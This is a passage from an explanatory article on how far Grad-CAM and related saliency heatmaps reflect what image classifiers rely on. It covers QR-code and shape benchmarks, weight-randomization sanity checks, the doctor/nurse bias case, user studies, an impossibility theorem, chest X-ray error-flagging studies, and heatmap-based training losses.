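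The result fits the known weakness of Average Drop, which rewards a map for revealing more of the image. That weakness matters more here because many of the shapes are tiny, so a broad map is nearly all error. Their small size also helps ARCC, which rewards small maps. FunnyBirds independently supports the low ranking of Average Drop, but it too has compact objects on uninformative backgrounds. The ranking also comes from CAM maps taken at the shallowest stage of each network, not at the usual last layer.

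Even here, the mask only approximates what the network used. It rules out the background as a source of class information, but it doesn't show which part of the shape mattered. A network could identify a square from one corner, and a faithful map of that corner would match the mask poorly. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, a network also has to respond to what is inside the ring. Domeniconi and colleagues list the lack of natural variety as a limitation and plan to add more kinds of object, more complex backgrounds and partly hidden objects.

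### QR codes

*CAMBENCH-QR* (Chakraborty, Dasgupta and Chaurasia, 2025) tests heatmaps on QR codes, which have a fixed layout. Every code has large squares in three corners, called finder patterns, and two timing lines between them, made of alternating black and white modules (small squares). A scanner needs these structures to read the code. The benchmark generates images with and without QR codes, including look-alikes such as checkerboards, and records exactly where each structure lies. It then measures how much of a heatmap falls on the structures and how much falls outside the code.

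The results below are for the last convolutional block of ResNet-50, first with the pretrained network frozen below a new linear layer and then with that block trained further. EigenGrad-CAM keeps only the dominant pattern in the gradient-weighted feature maps.

| Method | Finder patterns, frozen | Outside the code, frozen | Finder patterns, trained | Outside the code, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
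| XGrad-CAM | 26.5% | 6.1% | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| LayerCAM | 16.1% | 1.1% | 31.3% | 1.9% |
| EigenGrad-CAM | 13.5% | 0.4% | 34.9% | 1.2% |

Chakraborty and colleagues treat low leakage as a sign of a better explanation and conclude that EigenGrad-CAM gives the cleanest maps. But ResNet-50 uses global average pooling, so XGrad-CAM reproduces the CAM map here. The method with the worst leakage result is therefore the only one in the table with a proof of faithfulness at that layer. If the network did use cells outside the code, a map that hid them would score better even though it explained less.

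The masks are exact, but the classifier doesn't have to use the structures they mark. A network could distinguish a QR code from a checkerboard by the irregular texture of the code's modules, which is visible anywhere in the code. The same problem affects the finder score. In the smallest standard QR code, the finder patterns cover 147 of the 441 modules, so a map spread evenly over the code would put 33% of its values on them. The finder patterns cover a smaller share of larger codes. Most of the scores in the table are below 33%, so they don't show that the heatmaps are concentrated on the finder patterns.

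Training the last block more than doubled EigenGrad-CAM's finder score, although accuracy was close to 100% before and after. The finder score thus depends on the network as well as the explanation method. To separate the two, the benchmark also covers up individual structures and tests whether the class score falls most for the ones the heatmap marks, but this brings back the problem of unfamiliar images. QR codes also have a much more rigid layout than most objects in photographs, so good alignment here is weak evidence of how a method would perform on a photograph of a cat.

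### Replacing the trained weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced another test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). It checks whether a heatmap changes when the network does, so it doesn't require knowing the correct heatmap. They replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. The network soon recognizes nothing, so a heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change. In a companion test, they compare heatmaps from a network trained on shuffled labels with heatmaps from one trained on the correct labels.

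*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists the three measures used to compare the maps: rank correlation of pixel values, a structural similarity index, and correlation between histograms of edge directions. Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed.

Grad-CAM passes because randomizing the last layer's weights also randomizes the channel weights, which turns the heatmap into an arbitrary mixture of the same feature maps. The two methods that fail share the fine detail of guided backpropagation, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes both as essentially edge detectors.

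For some other methods, Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps still looked similar even though the ranking of the pixels had changed. The test's result can therefore depend on how similarity is measured. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that it also depends on how the weights are randomized. The paper suggests that random weights may make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. A gradient-based heatmap could then change because of the noise, which would look like sensitivity to what the network had learned.

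*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the test also depends on the images used, and proposes a revised version with tasks designed to control for this. Each image contains two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. One network learns to name the digit and another to name the shape, so they should produce different heatmaps for the same image, and both should differ from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version, with maps that highlighted the object that determined the label. Plain backpropagation's maps did the same, so the revised test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

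The two results for guided backpropagation are compatible. When a picture has one prominent object, an edge map of that object looks much the same whatever the upper layers do. With two objects, the method can show which one the network uses, even if the fine detail within that object is only edges. Failing the original test is therefore a good reason to distrust a map's fine detail, but it doesn't prove that the map contains no information about the network.

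Passing the test proves even less. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls it a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and filled the heatmap with noise would pass, because changing any weight would change the whole map. Grad-CAM also passes, yet it highlights animals in a part of the image that the network cannot use.

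## What a heatmap can and cannot reveal about a network's reliance

A faithful heatmap is warm exactly where the network found evidence for the class, so it supports claims only about the location of that evidence. Readers usually want to infer more, such as which property of the image the network used there or how it would respond to a different image. If a faithful heatmap is red on a bird's head, a reader can conclude that the network found its evidence there, but not that it recognized the shape of the beak or would answer differently if the beak were missing.

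### Place, property and response to change

Two networks can produce the same correct heatmap for an image while relying on different features of it. Suppose two GAP networks recognize bananas, one with a channel that detects yellow and the other with a channel that detects long curved outlines. Given a photograph of a banana on a table, each channel outputs 4 in the same cell and 0 elsewhere, and each has a weight of 1. The heatmaps are therefore identical, and because CAM's proof covers both networks, both heatmaps divide the score correctly among the cells. But if someone paints the banana blue, the first network's score falls to 0 and the second's stays the same.

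To find out which property of a region a network relies on, one has to change that property while keeping the location fixed. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues did this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The ImageNet networks of the time mostly classified the pictures by texture, while people went by shape. Some much larger models have since moved closer to people's preference for shape. A heatmap would probably have highlighted the animal whether a network relied on its shape or its texture.

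Predicting how the network will respond to an edited image is even harder. On a GAP network, a cell's value is exactly proportional to the drop in score that would occur if all responses in that cell became zero, but no edit to a photograph does only that. Painting over the banana replaces its responses with the paint's and changes neighbouring cells whose receptive fields include the paint. Evidence elsewhere in the picture may also make up for the loss. DeGrave and colleagues learned how their COVID-19 classifiers responded to laterality markers by swapping the markers and running the networks again.

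### The doctor and nurse classifier

Knowing which part of an image a heatmap highlights can be enough to uncover a serious fault. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the 250 most relevant pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on held-out pictures from the same search engine, but its accuracy on the test set was only 82%. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted people's faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The search results had a strong gender bias, with men in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures.

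Selvaraju and colleagues then added female doctors and male nurses to the training set while keeping the number of pictures per class the same. After retraining, the network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

The heatmaps highlighted the face, but a face shows age, expression and glasses as well as gender. The researchers used the pattern of errors and the make-up of the training set to infer that the network relied on gender, then tested that idea by retraining it. Gender was probably not the only cue. A rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for 85.5% of the search results (the average of 78% and 93%), but for only half of a test set with as many women as men in each profession. If the actual test set was close to that balance, a network with 82% accuracy must also have used other cues, such as clothing or equipment.

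Counting the errors separately for men and women would have revealed the same bias without Grad-CAM, but only to someone who had already thought to check for gender bias. The heatmaps gave the researchers a reason to check. The eight-point gain is less certain, because it comes from a single example and it is unclear from the description whether both figures refer to the same test pictures.

### What people learn from looking

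In the original paper, Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people who don't build networks. They took photographs with exactly two kinds of object, made maps for 90 combinations of photograph and class, and asked 43 crowd workers which of the two classes each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone.

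Guided Grad-CAM clearly improves on guided backpropagation, but if the workers could choose only between the two classes, guessing would give 50%, and Guided Grad-CAM was about 11 points better than that. The improvement must come from the coarse Grad-CAM map, since the method adds nothing else to guided backpropagation. The task was also narrow, because someone can recognize that a map belongs to "cat" without knowing what the network would do with another picture of a cat.

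In another experiment, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The workers picked the better network, but guided backpropagation alone produced most of that preference, even though it fails the weight randomization test. The workers may have noticed mainly how finely the lower layers of each network respond to edges.

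*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) measured whether people who had studied a classifier's heatmaps could predict its output on new images. The benefit varied widely across three tasks and 1,150 participants. Heatmaps helped people notice that a classifier for huskies and wolves relied on the background, but they did little for a task with two similar ImageNet classes. This fits the fact that heatmaps show only where the network found evidence. A heatmap can separate the background from the animal because they are in different places. When both classes depend on the same part of an animal, the viewer needs to know what the network detected there.

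In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) showed people explanations from Grad-CAM and several other methods and asked them to judge whether individual predictions were right. The explanations increased trust even in wrong predictions, and people could not reliably use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The original Grad-CAM paper contains an early sign of the same problem. Selvaraju and colleagues examined pictures that VGG-16 had misclassified and found that many of the errors looked reasonable once they saw the map for the wrong class. A map that makes an error understandable helps a developer who already knows the prediction was wrong, but it also makes the error more convincing to someone who doesn't.

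### Cues that nobody suspects

The bias in the doctor and nurse case was easy to find because the cue was in a distinct part of the picture and had a familiar social meaning. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases without these advantages. They added artificial cues to training images, such as a small tag or a blurred background, and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. They tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to a user who didn't know what the cue was.

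The explanations were ineffective in this situation, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as the blur. Attribution methods also appeared to show reliance on a spurious cue that the network did not use.

A user who suspects that the network relies on a tag can check whether the heatmap is red there. Without that suspicion, the user has to notice that the map as a whole looks wrong, which requires knowing what a normal map looks like. A blurred background has no distinct location to check. A faithful map might be warm across the background, and a viewer could reasonably conclude that the network relied on the scenery. If the network relied on the blur instead, replacing the scenery with an equally blurred beach would leave the prediction unchanged, and the user still would not know the cause.

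False alarms matter as much in practice. A team that sees heat on a hospital's label may spend weeks removing the label from its training data even though the network never used it. The team can easily test this first by covering or swapping the label in a few dozen images and checking whether the scores change. When nobody already suspects a cue, a heatmap can at best give the team ideas about what to test.

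### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some kinds of explanation can't reliably answer questions about how a network responds to change. The theorem covers methods that are linear and complete (in the sense of conservation), such as integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. It assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class of functions, a condition neural networks easily satisfy, and that the user knows nothing about the model beyond the attribution.

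One feature is enough to show the idea. Let $a$ be the brightness of a pixel, with a value of 1 in the image and a baseline of 0, and compare two models:

$$f_1(a)=a\qquad\qquad f_2(a)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-\tfrac12)$$

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, so any complete method must give the pixel an attribution of 1 in both. But $f_2$ rises to 1.5 at $a=\frac12$ and then falls back to 1. Making the pixel slightly brighter therefore raises the first score and lowers the second.

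Suppose a user has a rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether a brighter pixel would raise the score. The attribution is the same for both models, so the rule returns "yes" with the same probability $p$ for each. It is correct with probability $p$ for $f_1$ and $1-p$ for $f_2$, so its average accuracy over the two models is 1/2, the same as a coin toss. The theorem extends this result to models with many features and to several practical tasks, including finding spurious features.

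The theorem describes the worst case, so integrated gradients may still be informative on some networks. A user who knows more about the model, for example that it is nearly linear around the image, can do better than this worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that running the model on changed inputs often answers the question directly, and in the example one more run at $a=1.01$ is enough.

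The theorem mostly does not apply to Grad-CAM. On networks with several fully connected layers, Grad-CAM's map is not complete. If $a$ were a response in the explained layer instead of a pixel, Grad-CAM would multiply it by gradients of 1 and −1 in the two models, so it would distinguish them. It would still be wrong about the contribution in the second model, because it would give −1 to a response that raised the score from 0 to 1. On a GAP network, the map before the ReLU is complete and linear with respect to the last feature maps, apart from the bias. But only one linear layer follows those feature maps, so the class of possible models is no longer rich, and each cell's value determines what happens when its responses change.

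The difficulty returns in the layers below, which the heatmap doesn't explain. Suppose the convolutional layers compute $f_1$ in one network and $f_2$ in another, and the result is the single response in the last feature map, with a weight of 1. The response and its gradient are both 1 in each network, so Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps, even though brightening the pixel has opposite effects. Being exempt from the theorem is therefore of little practical help to a user who wants to know how a network would respond to a different photograph, since that depends on how it responds to changes in pixels.

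### Evidence from radiology

Medical imaging has produced the largest tests of whether heatmaps help people who must act on a prediction. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating findings on chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, two experienced radiologists outlined the reference areas, and three others provided a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was the best of the methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the human readers. *CLARiTy* (2025), which cites the study, explains that Grad-CAM's maps are often large and regularly shaped, so they fit irregular or multiple lesions badly.

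This is a result about localization, so it leaves open whether the maps or the networks were at fault.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ask whether a hospital that buys a classifier could use heatmaps to flag wrong predictions. The hospital has no labels for its new patients, but it does have heatmaps. These could serve as a warning if a map that highlighted an odd place meant that the prediction was probably wrong.

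A DenseNet-121, which is a GAP network, and a vision transformer were trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Both were tested on other NIH patients, on the CheXpert dataset from Stanford, and on the VinDr-CXR dataset from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about 12 kinds of finding. On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the peak of the Grad-CAM map was inside the reference area 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. The radiologists' points were inside it 88.8% of the time.

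To score a map without a radiologist, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly it concentrates on the chest. If $R$ is the region of the lungs and heart, the score is

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the map's total value inside }R}{\text{share of the image that }R\text{ covers}}$$

An even map scores 1. If the chest fills 60% of the image and holds 96% of the map's value, $E$ is 1.6, which is typical of their DenseNet maps. They then checked whether $E$ was higher for correct positive findings than for false alarms, using AUROC, which here is the chance that a correct finding scores higher than a false alarm. For comparison, they also calculated the AUROC for the model's confidence, measured by how far its output lay above the threshold for calling a finding positive.

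| Test data, DenseNet-121 | AUROC of map concentration | AUROC of model confidence | Change from adding the map to an error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| VinDr-CXR (Hanoi) | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

At the first two sites, the maps were no better than guessing. They carried some information in Hanoi, but the error detector in the last column got worse there. Chapagai and colleagues had fitted it on NIH patients, where predictions with concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at a given confidence. This relation was reversed in Hanoi, so the detector adjusted its output in the wrong direction. Much of the reversal probably reflects which findings were common at each hospital and how often each was wrong. Even after they refitted the detector with local labels, the maps did not help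 it detect false alarms.

On a GAP network, a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest, just as it does for a correct finding. The heatmap faithfully shows where the evidence lies but not what it is, so it can't show that the network mistook a harmless shadow for a tumour.

$E$ is a crude summary because a map centred on the wrong lung can score as high as one centred on the lesion. Location was more informative when radiologists' outlines were available. In CheXpert, the peak of the DenseNet's heatmap was inside the outline for 68.7% of the true findings it had flagged, compared with 54.1% of all outlined findings. But a hospital that already has the outlines doesn't need the warning. The study also had no human readers, who might notice things that $E$ misses. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study of clinicians that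 gives little reason for optimism, since showing explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

Results also depend on the architecture. For the transformer, the concentration of the Grad-CAM maps agreed poorly with that of maps from two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP (rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.22). LIME and SHAP agreed much better with each other (0.51 to 0.62). Grad-CAM therefore seems to explain this transformer poorly, although agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is right.

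*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) compares Grad-CAM on five architectures trained to classify lung CT slices as normal, benign or malignant. According to the abstract, the maps are much less faithful for the vision transformer than for most of the convolutional networks. But in discussing the example maps, Panboonyuen praises the transformer for locating lesions precisely and criticizes the ResNets for diffuse or misplaced maps. These claims would contradict each other if they referred to the same quality, but a map can fit the lesion well and still be unfaithful.

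That discussion is based on ten slices judged by eye, which is too few to rank architectures. DenseNet-161's heatmaps often highlighted the edges of the slices, and Panboonyuen suspects that the network relied on a shortcut there. That is possible, but cells at the edge of a deep network's grid can respond to pixels much nearer the middle. The network's accuracy of 88%, second only to the transformer's 89%, doesn't show whether it used a shortcut. Blanking the edges and measuring the change in the score would test this directly.

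### Training a network on its heatmap

If a heatmap shows a network relying on the wrong place, one response is to train the network until the map looks right. AxialNet's mask loss did this for CT scans by penalizing heat outside the relevant organ. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, also reward heat inside the object. Let $H_{ij}$ be the Grad-CAM map, scaled to between 0 and 1, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Their method computes the average heat inside and outside the object,

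$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}}\qquad\qquad \beta=\frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}(1-M_{ij})}$$

and adds $\beta-\alpha$ to the usual classification loss. Suppose an object covers two cells with heat of 0.9 and 0.5, and the two cells outside it have 0.2 and 0. Then $\alpha=0.7$, $\beta=0.1$ and the added term is −0.6. Raising the 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the term to −0.8. CAMAL therefore encourages the map to cover the whole object, whereas AxialNet's loss lets allowed cells stay blank.

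Training needs a heatmap for every image at every step, which would be slow with one backward pass per image. Hundal and colleagues add up the class scores of all images in a batch and run a single backward pass from the sum. As long as no image affects another's score, this gives each image the same gradient as a separate backward pass would.

CAMAL was tested on six architectures and three datasets (breast ultrasound images, pet breeds and flowers). The table shows four of the 18 combinations, with the IoU between the heatmap and the object. All figures are percentages.

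| Network and data | IoU, ordinary training | IoU, CAMAL | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ultrasound | 14.4 | 33.9 | 80.1 | 84.1 |
| ResNet-18, pets | 10.8 | 67.2 | 73.9 | 78.2 |
| ViT-B/16, pets | 7.9 | 79.9 | 86.6 | 84.0 |
| MaxViT-T, flowers | 1.8 | 71.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

IoU rose sharply in every combination, and average accuracy rose in 16 of 18. Training changed MaxViT's heatmaps almost completely but barely changed its accuracy, so a well-placed heatmap is not in itself evidence of a sound classifier.

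Hundal and colleagues also report that CAMAL improves faithfulness. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the area under the deletion curve by 13.6% and raised the area under the insertion curve by 6.4%. The larger gains they emphasize, 39% and 35.3%, are relative to a version of the training that takes its reference areas from CLIP instead of from human-checked outlines. That version is a weak baseline, since its maps had an IoU of 2.5% on pets with ResNet-18, compared with 10.8% for ordinary training.

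Even the smaller gains may not mean that the explanations became more accurate. The two sets of maps come from different networks, and deletion and insertion scores depend on the network as well as the map. ResNet-18 is a GAP network, so before the ReLU, Grad-CAM at its last feature maps divides the class score correctly among the cells, however the network was trained. If deletion and insertion scores improve there, the improvement probably comes from a change in the network itself. For example, the network may now draw its evidence from one compact area, which a deletion test removes quickly.

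A good insertion score also doesn't show how the network reaches its answer. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimized maps directly for insertion. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, these maps scored 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but they looked like noise. The masked images also produced internal activations very different from those of the original image. On blank images, the procedure gave spurious attributions at rates of 92% to 98%, compared with at most 0.4% for versions that had to preserve the original activations. CAMAL doesn't optimize insertion, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that a region can restore a prediction through detectors other than the ones that originally produced it.

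Hundal and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out images from the same datasets, where any spurious cue would still predict the label. A better test of whether CAMAL reduces reliance on such cues would use images in which the cue no longer predicts the label, such as the balanced pictures of doctors and nurses.

Outlining objects by hand takes a lot of work, so other methods do without outlines. In *Batch-CAM*, Ignesti, Moroni and Martinelli (2025) train a network to make each image's map resemble the average map for its class and to keep the maps in a training batch consistent with one another. They report more coherent maps and competitive accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes. They also conclude from a qualitative analysis of reconstructed images that the method suppresses spurious features.

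Encouraging consistent heatmaps within a class is weak protection against the spurious cues that matter most. If every tumour image has a cross in the same corner, a network that relies on the cross produces nearly identical maps for all of them. These maps match the class average almost perfectly, so the added losses don't reduce its reliance on the cross. This failure is unlikely to show up on MNIST, where the digits are centred on a plain background.

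In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on brain scans with three types of tumour. The method rewards a network during training when flipping or cropping an image changes the Grad-CAM map in the same way. They trained a ResNet-50 with and without this reward, kept each patient's images together when splitting the data, and averaged the results over five splits.

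| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Peak of the map inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map's value inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal by regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps localized the tumours better, but the faithfulness tests gave mixed results. Insertion improved, deletion got worse, and a test that removes whole regions showed no difference. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localization isn't evidence of better faithfulness. They used one dataset, one architecture and one random seed, so the small differences in the faithfulness scores may not mean much, but those differences clearly don't match the gain in localization.

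Even after consistency training, 82% of the average map's value lay outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, the map peaked inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of images, yet both networks classified more than 94% of them correctly. Earlier work on the same dataset showed that tumour type can be predicted from other parts of the scan, partly because radiologists chose different slices of the brain for different tumours. The maps are consistent with a network that uses this shortcut, but Akter and colleagues rightly do not conclude that it does. Confirming it would require scans in which the choice of slice does not predict the diagnosis.
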